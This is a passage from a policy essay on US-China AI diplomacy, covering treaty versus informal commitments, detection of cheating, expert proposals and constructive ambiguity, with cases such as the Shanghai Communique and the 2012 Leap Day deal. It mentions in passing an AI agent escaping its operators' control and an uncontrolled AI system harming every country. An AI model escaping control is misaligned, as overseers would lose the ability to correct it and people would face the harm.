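Suppose instead that a government notices cheating only with probability *p*. The cheater still gains 2 points now, but loses the later points only if caught. Complying then requires *d* to be at least 1/(1 + *p*). The required weight rises from 0.5 when detection is certain to about 0.67 when the chance of detection is one half, and to about 0.91 when it is one in ten. If cheating is never detected, no weight below 1 is enough. Delayed detection also raises the required weight, to about 0.84 if a government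 can cheat for four rounds before the other finds out.

The governments must also agree on what counts as cheating, which is difficult without a shared text. Suppose China discovers that Washington never reported an accident at an American laboratory. American officials might honestly have thought the accident too small to report, but under the strict rule in the model, China would permanently stop reporting its own. Overlooking a first offence makes the arrangement more likely to survive such misunderstandings, but it also reduces the penalty for a single deliberate deception.

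The model also assumes that there is no known final round and that the stakes stay the same. Both assumptions are doubtful for a race to superintelligence. A government that expected to win a permanent advantage within two years would care little about cooperation afterwards, and its rival, seeing this, would have less reason to cooperate now. The assumptions are more reasonable for routine incident reports, because the embarrassment of reporting an accident will probably be about the same from year to year.

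Even when all the assumptions hold, the model shows only that cooperation is possible. If each government expects the other to cheat in every round, both will cheat, and neither can do better by complying alone. A public exchange of promises might help the two sides settle on cooperation, because each would learn what the other expects.

The actual understandings differ greatly in how easily violations could be detected. Journalists, whistleblowers or spies would expose some hidden AI incidents. But whether a person really decided to launch an operation is recorded mainly inside a country's own command system. For the Lima and Shenzhen understandings, the chance of detection in peacetime may be close to zero, and the threat of retaliation would then deter almost nothing. If these understandings hold, it is probably because each government wants humans in charge for its own reasons.

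### Whether the 2024 affirmation changed anything

The main doubt about Lima is that each side promised only what it would have done anyway. The American record supports this doubt, because the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That policy is stricter than the Lima sentence, since it also covers the information behind the decision, so Washington gave up nothing in Lima.

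Before the affirmation, China had made no comparable public commitment, and an American arms control official had urged it to make one only six months earlier. The affirmation therefore changed China's public position, but it is much less clear that it changed any Chinese plan. The Communist Party keeps very tight control of China's armed forces, and it is hard to see why Xi would want an AI program to be able to start a nuclear war without him.

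The usual reply is that a public affirmation makes reversal harder. A general who proposed an automatic launch system would now have to ask the president to contradict his own published words, which other governments could quote. This seems right for an open change of policy but has less force against a secret one, because nobody can embarrass a government over a system they don't know about. The lack of a definition of human control weakens the argument further, because a government could automate almost everything except the final keystroke and still say that humans were in control.

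A better argument for the affirmation is that it could reassure each side about the other. Even if both governments intend to keep humans in charge, each may suspect the other of automating its forces to gain speed, and may feel pressure to do the same. This is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance has some value. But a government that was secretly automating would also have been happy to affirm human control, since it would give up nothing by doing so and might make its rival relax. The Lima sentence should therefore make each side only slightly more confident about the other.

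The affirmation has been more useful as a starting point for later diplomacy. Sun has proposed extending it to other nuclear powers and working out detailed controls, and the understanding Bessent described in Shenzhen would apply the same principle to conventional forces. Progress has been slow, and the two countries held no official AI talks for well over a year after Lima. On the available evidence, the affirmation probably changed neither country's nuclear forces, but it made an open reversal somewhat harder and gave officials on both sides an agreed sentence to build on.

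## The case for and against binding form

The United States and China could leave the Lima sentence and the September incident channel as they are or write them into a treaty. The better choice depends on what legal force would add to their existing promises and how much harm they would suffer if a promise failed.

### What a treaty should add

A government that breaks a promise damages its reputation, and other governments will offer less in return for its next promise. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, compares reputation to collateral that a state pledges when it makes a promise. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, says that governments by convention use treaties to pledge more of it. Breaking a treaty should therefore damage a government's reputation more than breaking a political commitment, and a government that expects the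 greater damage should cheat less often.

The threat of a damaged reputation does little to deter governments with little reputation to lose. It also depends on a breach in one field damaging a government's credibility in others, which governments try hard to prevent. In the nineteenth century, the United States often broke its treaties with Native American nations and tried to present those treaties as separate from its treaties with European countries. A government that broke an AI treaty could likewise call superintelligence a unique emergency, and its trading partners might accept that.

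Ratification is supposed to add evidence of domestic support. In 1978 the US Senate approved the main Panama Canal treaty with one vote to spare, after heavy lobbying and significant amendments. Panama then knew that the American commitment had passed about the hardest political test available. Ratifying an AI treaty would give China similar evidence of American support, but it would give the United States much less evidence of Chinese support, because approval by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress is close to a formality.

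A treaty also binds the state, so its duties should outlast the leader who accepted them. But American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, so how long a treaty lasts depends heavily on its exit clause. If a treaty leads a country to pass new laws on AI companies, those laws may last longer than the treaty, since a new government would have to repeal them.

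The last premise is that treaties come with rules for disputes. The law of treaties covers how to interpret a text and when one party may suspend its duties after a serious breach by the other, but many treaties do not provide a court or other body to settle disputes. Guzman found dispute-resolution provisions in only 20 of 100 treaties, and 12 of those 20 were treaties protecting foreign investors. Koremenos's figure is higher, at about half, perhaps because the two counted different things. As Guzman notes, an injured government cannot easily convince outsiders that the other side was at fault if no neutral body has judged the facts. An AI treaty without such a body would therefore lose much of the reputational advantage that is the main reason for having a treaty.

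### What informality saves

A political commitment can take effect as soon as leaders agree on it. Major arms treaties have taken years to negotiate. Lipson cites eight years for the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and seven for SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Jimmy Carter signed in 1979 and the Senate never approved. Eight years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, so AI could change greatly during a negotiation that long. But negotiators probably spent most of those years disagreeing about content, and an informal text with the same limits might have taken nearly as long. Informality saves time most reliably after signature, when a treaty would be waiting for ratification.

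Informal deals can also stay secret. To help end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Kennedy administration privately told Moscow that it expected to remove American missiles from Turkey. It could not have hidden that concession in a treaty, because ratification is public. Two governments might similarly want to warn each other about a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model without alerting attackers. But outsiders cannot notice when a government breaks a secret promise, so reputation does little to enforce it.

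Easy revision is a more doubtful advantage of informal agreements. Ronald Reagan's handling of SALT II shows its appeal. In 1982 he said that the United States would not undercut the unratified treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and in 1986 he abandoned its limits without any withdrawal procedure. But Guzman objects that negotiators can put any exit or amendment clause into a treaty, including exit without notice. On this view, informal agreements are easier to revise only because revisions do not have to go back to a legislature.

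In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) give a better argument for flexibility. A state may break a rule to exploit partners who keep it, or to push them towards a better rule. Informality reduces the consequences of both kinds of breach, so it suits rules that will probably go out of date, as rules on AI certainly will. But a government that trained a model above an old compute threshold would say it was updating the rule whatever its real motive, and its rival would probably assume it was exploiting the agreement.

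Informality should also reduce the damage when a government breaks a promise. A company that breaches a contract pays damages, so the other side gains what the company loses. States almost never pay each other damages. A government that breaks a treaty loses reputation, but its partner does not gain that reputation, so the two together are worse off. Guzman concludes that governments may sensibly choose a weaker form to limit this joint loss, even though they expect more violations as a result.

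An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose two governments together gain 10 if a promise is kept and nothing if it is broken. The violator loses 2 in reputation for breaking a political promise and 8 for breaking a treaty.

| | Political commitment | Treaty that prevents half of violations | Treaty that prevents one violation in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of violation | 40% | 20% | 35% |
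| Expected benefit of compliance | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Expected loss of reputation | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Joint value | 5.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 |

In this case, the treaty is worth having only if it reduces the chance of violation to below about 27 percent. If a government will cheat whenever it thinks it can win the race to superintelligence, a treaty might prevent few violations and still make each one more damaging. Guzman's draft predicts that states will use treaties, monitoring and courts more when an agreement has many parties, low stakes and little risk of violation. A US-Chinese limit on training would have two parties, enormous stakes and a serious risk of violation.

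Two features of AI count against this conclusion. Guzman assumes that a violator's lost reputation is worth nothing to its partner, but Washington and Beijing might each be pleased to see the other lose credibility with other countries. The joint loss between rivals would then be smaller than in his model. He also counts only the benefits to the two governments. If an uncontrolled AI system would harm every country, the form that suits Washington and Beijing may be too weak for everyone else.

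### Whether legal force improves compliance

All the arguments so far depend on states keeping treaties more faithfully than political commitments. Guzman assumes that they do. Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of Lipson's ideas about when states are better off keeping cooperation informal.

The broadest evidence on treaties comes from a synthesis that Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law, published with colleagues in 2022. Hoffman describes the search in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team screened 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. It then converted the results to a common statistical scale and combined the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

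Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The treaty with the most harmful results was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the researchers associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for ignoring them.

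Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature associated with better results was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. That should worry supporters of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reporting and domestic oversight and has no sanctions.

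Hoffman's team also found the largest effects when studies measured from the date of signing. Effects were much smaller when measured from ratification, and there were none when measured from entry into force, when a treaty's legal duties begin. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the law does. If so, a joint statement might achieve much of what a treaty does. But a government that plans to ratify often changes its policies in preparation, and a study that measured from entry into force would miss those changes.

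The synthesis covered only treaties, so it does not directly compare them with political commitments. It also excluded bilateral agreements, which matter most between the United States and China.

Selection also makes it hard to tell whether a treaty changes behavior, because states mostly sign what they already intend to do. Suppose that ten countries consider a treaty requiring safety tests on advanced AI models. Six already run such tests and sign it, while the other four run no such tests and stay out. A year later, every party is testing its models and no other country is, but the treaty did not cause this difference.

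Researchers have debated this problem using data on an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting currency payments. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had formally accepted the rule mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein reanalysed their compliance in 2005 and concluded that the conditions that led countries to accept the rule explained most of it, while the legal commitment explained little. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that the commitment still had an effect when they compared otherwise similar countries.

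Selection can also make treaties look less effective than they are, because governments may seek them for the hardest problems. It makes the finding on enforcement harder to interpret too, since a government will accept sanctions more readily if it already expects to comply.

Trade agreements may work well because each side can withdraw benefits from a partner that cheats. A government that abuses its own citizens does little harm to the other parties to a human rights treaty, so they have less reason to respond. An AI agreement would resemble a trade agreement in this respect. China could stop sharing incident reports if the United States did, and either could resume training if the other broke a pause. But violations would be harder to detect. An illegal tariff hurts an exporter, who complains, while a forbidden training run could go unnoticed outside the data centre. The evidence therefore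 gives little reason to want an AI treaty merely because it is binding, and more reason to want one that lets each side see a violation and respond.

### What experts want from Washington and Beijing

Most American commentators on the US-Chinese dialogue want to keep it informal, though they disagree about how much it should restrain the two countries. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), thinks mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now.

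The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would accept talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms but no formal limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that states defeat treaties either by leaving openly, as Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system, or by cheating in secret, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. The honest party is then worse off than if it had never signed. R Street thinks an AI treaty would be especially easy to cheat on, because AI has nothing as measurable as a warship's tonnage.

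Advocates of limits can reply that inspectors could count chips and developers can record the operations in a training run. R Street would presumably answer that neither number measures capability. That is true, but inspectors could still detect a very large violation with a rough measure. R Street's objection is strongest against limits on research and weakest against a signed duty to report accidents, which would not slow American companies.

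In a July 2026 Brookings article, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want technical experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. Neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima affirmation as a possible model, since the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. Their short list of subjects includes cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and unreliable systems in critical infrastructure.

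Such an exchange has the same limit as parallel restraint, because an expert who learns of a better safety test cannot make a racing government slow down to use it. Testing methods can also reveal how to get around a model's safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines might come later, once the exchange has built some trust. MacCarthy's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites as precedent U.S.-Soviet cooperation on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques. But those techniques served treaties the two countries were negotiating, so the example supports technical exchange better than it supports avoiding negotiation.

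Chris McGuire, who led US policy towards China on AI in the Biden administration, wants to negotiate. The Brookings article quotes him as seeking agreements that would probably "place some constraints on China's development of AI", with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". But he expects Beijing to bargain in bad faith, so in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* he recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls, which would stay off the agenda.

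It is unclear why China would accept limits on its AI while the United States was also cutting off its chips. McGuire argues that only such pressure will change China's calculations. Other experts think a safety dialogue would require looser controls, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China may also have its own reasons to cooperate. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that China fears American companies will build powerful hacking tools, deny it access to them and leave its networks exposed. That fear gives China a reason to agree on misuse and crisis communication, but little reason to accept a lasting disadvantage in capability.

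Paul Triolo, a technology analyst also at the Asia Society, proposes a crisis mechanism in which the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. He also suggests that Washington consider helping China use advanced models to defend critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much before the two sides trust each other, and Triolo himself has called Chinese access to American models "politically radioactive".

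Crisis channels are useful precisely when trust is low, so the objection seems weaker against the mechanism than against the red lines. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose modeling a standing dialogue on the US and Chinese militaries' talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. A written agreement provided for the maritime talks, but China still cancelled them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

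Treaty proposals such as the superintelligence draft would set enforceable limits on AI development. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls plans of this kind "wide-eyed", pointing out that American negotiators struggled to get even modest statements out of China. Treaty advocates can answer that a modest statement would not stop a race in which each side gains by cheating, and that governments may want a finished draft if an accident suddenly changes the politics. That possibility is a good reason to write treaties now, but it does not show that either government would sign one. An accident might equally convince each of them to race harder.

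In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* made a less demanding proposal. It urged the two governments to discuss the speed of advanced AI development without first committing to limits. The outcomes the governments published that month did not mention pacing.

### Three Chinese proposals

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several proposals that Chinese scholars published around the Beijing summit. None of the three below would require a treaty.

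Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She prefers narrow work such as exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, a shared terminology and a channel for incidents, partly because a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She also argues that the idea of an AI race distorts incentives on both sides, but narrow projects would not change those incentives. Still, an exercise that prevented one false alarm would be worth holding even if the race continued.

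Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the Lima affirmation to Britain, France and Russia and bring it to the UN, while the United States and China settle more detailed controls and red lines that both accept. Details are harder to agree on with more countries involved, and Sun's plan partly avoids this problem by leaving them to the United States and China. Britain and France publicly committed to human control in 2022, so Russia would be the valuable addition.

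Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three conditions: reciprocity, a limited scope and openness to developing countries. China would share incident reports and evaluation methods but would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that the United States alone defined. McGuire's lopsided constraints would clearly not meet these conditions. Cai's demand for openness conflicts somewhat with her wish for a limited scope, and Hoffman's team found hints that treaties negotiated in larger forums have weaker effects. China could meet both aims by using the new Shanghai organisation for broad membership and the bilateral dialogue for sensitive subjects.

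All of these proposals need officials who can carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy. A treaty could oblige both governments to build one, though they could also do so without a treaty.

### Rules that go out of date

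Even governments that wanted a binding AI agreement would have trouble keeping it current. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given capability halves each year. A training limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^23 within three years to prevent the same systems from being trained, and many treaties take longer than that to amend.

The usual solution is a binding core with technical annexes. The core contains duties that should not need to change, such as reporting incidents, admitting inspectors and passing the necessary domestic laws. The annexes contain compute thresholds, lists of chips and the definition of an incident, and the parties can revise them faster, without ratifying the whole treaty again. Civil aviation has worked roughly like this since the 1940s. The UN's aviation agency adopts standards as annexes to a convention, and a country that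 cannot follow one must say how its rules differ. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten some existing limits in a similar way.

Critics can object that annexes only shift the dispute to who controls them. Whoever sets the compute threshold determines most of what the treaty requires, and American senators may hesitate to approve a core text whose practical meaning officials could later change. Negotiators could reassure them by specifying in the core text how much each annex may change without a new vote. But in a treaty between two rivals, either could still refuse every revision, leaving the old threshold in place as models became more capable.

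To prevent this, the treaty could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop. A government that refused to negotiate would get a stricter limit instead of a looser one. But if algorithms improved more slowly than the drafters expected, the schedule would start to ban harmless models, and one party might decide that leaving was easier than persuading the other to change the annex.

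## When vague wording helps an agreement and when it undoes it

Technical annexes let governments sign a treaty before they have settled every detail. Governments can also leave a point in the main text open on purpose, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. Parties who disagree can then accept the same text without resolving their disagreement.

### Four ways to leave a point open

A word in an agreement can have two distinct meanings. In the decision on autonomous weapons, for example, "elaborate" could mean drafting a treaty or only discussing one further. The two meanings require different conduct, so one side will eventually be disappointed.

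A word with unclear boundaries usually causes fewer disputes, because the parties agree about the clear cases. Governments would agree that an invasion is a "major" military operation and a routine patrol is not, but they could disagree about a single air strike.

Negotiators can also leave a point out. Neither the American nor the Chinese account of the AI incident channel mentions accidents inside private laboratories. Such an omission is risky because one government may assume that the general wording covers the case while the other assumes it doesn't, and neither has any reason to ask.

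Finally, governments can openly postpone a question. In the text of the Paris Call that the Dutch government published, the signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help, "and what its scope could be". The wording makes clear that they have not yet created one. Postponement is the most honest of these methods, but it gives leaders the least to announce.

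### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why

Constructive ambiguity helps leaders whose legislators, generals or voters might reject a clear concession, because each leader can defend the reading that suits the audience at home. It also lets cooperation begin before the details are settled, as happened with the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

Governments can also agree on conduct while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) explains that people in a legal dispute often agree on a result and on narrow reasons for it, but not on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein's lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea to democratic discussion and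 cite John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on "secondary ends".

The United States and China could, for example, promise to warn each other within 72 hours if an AI agent escapes its operators' control. Washington might care most about attacks on American companies and Beijing about disorder at home, but they would never have to reconcile these concerns.

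That promise is fairly exact and leaves only its justification open. Constructive ambiguity often does the opposite, letting governments agree on a phrase without agreeing on what they will do. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) covers both cases, distinguishing agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. Abstract formulations work well in constitutions partly because courts later decide what they require. Most AI agreements give no court that power, so agreement on practices seems the safer model for them.

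Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wrote about researchers, some worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and others about much more powerful future systems. Both groups might support limits on publishing research that is easy to misuse, one to prevent fraud and the other to prevent catastrophe. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit urgent problems and disagreements that are unlikely to be resolved soon. US-Chinese relations on AI seem to meet both conditions.

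They also describe three weaknesses of incompletely theorized agreements. Such an agreement can be brittle, because the parties have not examined where their agreement ends. It is a stopgap, and adopting it too early may cut off a discussion that would have led to a better policy. A careless version may cover only a broad principle. Unlike a certification scheme with specified safety tests, the statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" does not tell people what to do. They call this "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because it discourages debate about principles without producing any action. Much of the New Delhi declaration fits that description.

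An agreement that breaks easily is probably a bigger problem between rival governments than between researchers, because governments that fall out over an AI limit may start racing again, while researchers lose some influence over policy.

### The Shanghai Communiqué

When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the United States still recognised the rival Chinese government on Taiwan and was bound by treaty to defend it. Beijing and Taipei each claimed to be the government of all China.

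The communiqué issued in Shanghai at the end of the visit gave each side its own paragraph on Taiwan. In the version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Chinese government opposes "two Chinas", an "independent Taiwan" and any suggestion that Taiwan's status "remains to be determined". The United States "acknowledges" that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" hold that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it, and says it "does not challenge that position".

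Acknowledging a claim can mean accepting it or only noting that someone makes it. The American sentence also described a view that Beijing and Taipei officially shared, so Washington could sign it without choosing between them. PBS observes that the sentence avoided the question of who should govern the "one China".

The negotiators chose these words carefully. A draft from October 1971, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*, already used "acknowledges", but the United States only "takes note" of the position there, and the American sentence did not mention Taiwan being part of China. By February 1972, Beijing had won a stronger sentence, but the United States still had not accepted its claim.

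They also left some things unsaid. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had kept Secretary of State William Rogers out of the negotiations. When State Department officials finally saw the draft, they objected that it named every American defence treaty partner in Asia except Taiwan. The published communiqué mentions no defence treaties.

The two governments opened liaison offices in 1973 and full diplomatic relations in 1979. Washington then recognised Beijing as China's sole legal government and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, but *One China Framework at 50 (1972–2022)* stresses that Washington still only "acknowledged" the Chinese position on Taiwan. Kan (2011), in *China/Taiwan*, found American policy "somewhat ambiguous" even after four decades. According to Brookings' *A One-China Policy Primer* (2017), the American "one-China policy" takes a different position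 on Taiwan's legal status from Beijing's "one-China principle" and, unlike it, includes an interest in a peaceful process.

Fear of the Soviet Union probably did more than any wording to bring the two countries together, but if either had demanded a clear answer on Taiwan, the visit might well have failed. The ambiguous wording has also shown the brittleness that Stix and Maas warn about. Taiwan became a democracy in the 1990s, and many of its people no longer consider themselves Chinese, so the sentence about "all Chinese" on both sides now describes opinion there much less accurately.

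The two governments had more trouble with American arms sales to Taiwan. They could not settle the issue before 1979 and openly postponed it, but the United States kept selling weapons, so the dispute returned almost immediately. In the *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*, they reaffirmed the principles of the Shanghai text, and the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales gradually but gave no end date. President Ronald Reagan wrote privately that any reduction depended on China remaining peaceful towards Taiwan. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter jets, and the two governments still argue about arms sales.

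### Resolution 242

In the war of June 1967, Israel captured Egypt's Sinai peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Syria's Golan Heights. On 22 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which Britain had drafted. It called for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". It also called for an end to belligerency and affirmed every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries".

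The English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories". Arab governments and the Soviet Union understood "territories" to mean all of the captured land. They could cite the French version, "des territoires" ("from the territories"), and the preamble, which rejects "the acquisition of territory by war". Israel understood the word to mean some of the land, and could argue that the prewar lines were not secure. Britain's ambassador, Lord Caradon, resisted pressure to make the wording explicit, since clear wording either way would probably have lost votes he needed. Several delegates stated their own readings when the Council voted, so everyone knew about the disagreement.

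The resolution provided for a UN envoy, and the Swedish diplomat Gunnar Jarring took the post. In February 1971 Egypt told him it would make peace if Israel withdrew, and Israel replied that it would not return to the pre-war lines. His mission stalled, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973.

Resolution 242 proved more useful once Egypt and Israel negotiated through American mediators. Both accepted it as the basis for the Camp David accords of 1978. In their peace treaty the next year, Israel agreed to leave all of Sinai on a fixed timetable, and it completed the withdrawal in 1982. Since Sinai was about nine-tenths of the captured land, some Israeli officials have argued that Israel has largely carried out the withdrawal clause. Palestinians and Syrians reject that argument because Israel kept control of land they claim. In the West Bank, Israel built settlements while the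 boundary was undecided, which made withdrawal much harder to negotiate.

The vague wording gave Egypt and Israel a starting point, the exchange of land for peace, but they still had to agree on a border. Where the parties did not agree on one, each side could keep citing the resolution to support its own position.

### The Leap Day deal

American and North Korean diplomats met in Beijing on 23 and 24 February 2012 to discuss nuclear weapons, missiles and food aid. They drafted no joint text, and on 29 February each government issued its own statement. Officials began to speak of a "Leap Day deal", but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2012) pointed out that neither statement was a signed agreement. The table compares the two statements, using the copies that Veterans For Peace (2012) reproduced.

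| Subject | American statement | North Korean statement |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | No "long-range missile launches" | No "long-range missile launches" |
| Yongbyon, the main nuclear site | No nuclear activities, "including uranium enrichment" | No uranium enrichment |
| Plutonium reactor at Yongbyon | Inspectors to confirm that it is disabled | Not mentioned |
| Duration | Not stated | "While productive dialogues continue" |
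| Food aid, 240,000 tonnes | A "proposed package" with details to finalise | Something the United States "promised to offer" |
| Satellite launches | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Reporters noticed some of these differences at once. State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland conceded that the North Korean statement left out the reactor, but said of the rest, "We don't see any difference." She saw no need for another meeting to clarify the texts.

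Sixteen days after the statements, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. Satellite rockets use much the same technology as long-range missiles. Nuland insisted that American negotiators had "made clear unequivocally" that any satellite launch would be a deal-breaker, according to the Arms Control Association (2012). The American negotiator gives the same account in the Council of American Ambassadors' *North Korea’s New Leadership Fails its First Diplomatic Test*. North Korea replied that it had explained throughout the talks that satellites were not included.

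Both accounts could be true. In Arms Control Wonk's *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (2012), the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis argues that telling North Korea something is different from getting it to agree. He notes that the North Korean statement omitted the words "of any kind", which the two countries had used in 1999 and probably covered satellite launches as well as missiles. Negotiators also could have used the more exact wording of the Security Council's 2009 demand that North Korea stop "any launch using ballistic missile technology", which applied regardless of a launch's purpose.

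The United States suspended the food aid. On 31 March, North Korea's foreign ministry called the suspension a violation of the deal's "core articles" (KCNA, *FM Spokesman on U.S. Announcement of Suspension of Food Aid to DPRK*, 2012), although American officials had presented the aid as a separate humanitarian matter. The rocket took off on 13 April, only 44 days after the two statements, and soon exploded. North Korea renounced the deal days later, after the Security Council condemned the launch.

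Vague wording may not have been the main cause of the deal's collapse. Duyeon Kim (2012), in *N. Korea Launches Rocket, Kills U.S. Deal*, cites sources who said that Kim Jong Un, North Korea's new leader, could not defy his late father's order to launch. Brookings' *North Korea There They Go Again* suggests that Pyongyang thought it was gaining little from the deal. If either explanation is right, North Korea would probably have launched regardless of the wording. But if the diplomats had tried to write one sentence about launches together, they would probably have discovered their disagreement in February, before Washington announced a success.

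The Leap Day silence also differs from the ambiguity in Shanghai, which both sides knew about. Lewis thinks the North Koreans fully understood their omission, while the Americans believed they had settled the point. When only one side knows about an ambiguity, it works more as a way to mislead the other side than as a compromise.

### When vagueness is worth the risk

Negotiators who refuse vague wording may end up with no agreement at all, so they have to weigh that risk against the chance of a later dispute. Suppose a working agreement is worth *V*, and negotiators who insist on clear wording succeed with probability *s*. Vague wording always gets signatures, but with probability *q* a dispute over the open point destroys the agreement and leaves the parties worse off by *L* than if they had never signed. Vague wording is then the better choice if

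(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* > *sV*, or *q* < (1 − *s*)*V*/(*V* + *L*).

If *V* is 10, *L* is 5 and *s* is 0.4, the chance of a destructive dispute has to be below 40 percent. The model assumes that a clear agreement never fails, which favors clear wording.

Vague wording should help an agreement most when nobody has to act soon on the point left open, the parties have a forum where they can settle it, and compliance doesn't depend on it. A government that must act early has to choose a reading before the parties have agreed on one, which makes a dispute more likely. A forum lowers that risk by letting them settle the point first. If compliance depends on the open point, a dispute is both more likely and more damaging, because each side may mistake an honest difference in reading for cheating.

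| Open point | Early action needed? | Forum to settle it? | Compliance measured on it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status, 1972 | No | Yes, though it never did | No | Cooperation grew |
| Arms sales to Taiwan, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1982 | Repeated disputes, but relations survived |
| Israeli withdrawal, 1967 | Yes | Weak at first, stronger for Egypt later | Yes | Israel left Sinai, and other land remains in dispute |
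| Satellite launches, 2012 | Yes | Available but not used in time | Yes | The deal collapsed |

Four cases cannot prove the rule, especially since the rule is partly based on three of them. The arms sales show that an agreement can fail to meet two of the conditions and still last if both sides value the wider relationship enough. In the model, a high *V* makes a given risk more acceptable, and it probably also makes governments less willing to let a dispute become destructive. North Korea, by contrast, seems to have placed a low value on the Leap Day deal.

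Taiwan's status suggests that whether vague wording helps depends more on how soon the parties must act on the disputed point than on the forum. More than fifty years of talks have not settled the question, but the United States and China could trade and exchange ambassadors without answering it. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would force Washington to choose an interpretation, and the ambiguity would then stop being useful.

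### Three open phrases in AI diplomacy

Campaigners brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It could mean that a soldier picks each target, or only that the soldier approves targets that software has picked or has a few seconds to cancel an attack. The Pentagon's policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is no clearer.

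The phrase does little harm as the title of a negotiation, but it would be a poor rule in a treaty, because compliance would depend almost entirely on what it meant. Armed forces are already buying these weapons, so they cannot wait for a definition, and a weapon designed around one reading may stay in service for decades. The UN weapons talks could define the phrase, but any government can block a definition there.

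Negotiators could follow Sunstein and agree on a particular practice, such as requiring a person to approve each target. Some governments would accept this because they think letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and others because they fear an accidental war. They would still have to agree on exceptions for missile defence, where a person may be too slow.

Under the Paris Call, developers support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". There is a reasonable case for some discretion, since a minor update may not need new tests, outside evaluators could leak sensitive information, and a rigid testing rule would soon go out of date. But developers release new models every few months, and they decide for themselves whether outside testing is appropriate for each one. The phrase also limits their only direct promise on outside testing,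 so nobody can judge whether they have kept that promise without first interpreting the phrase.

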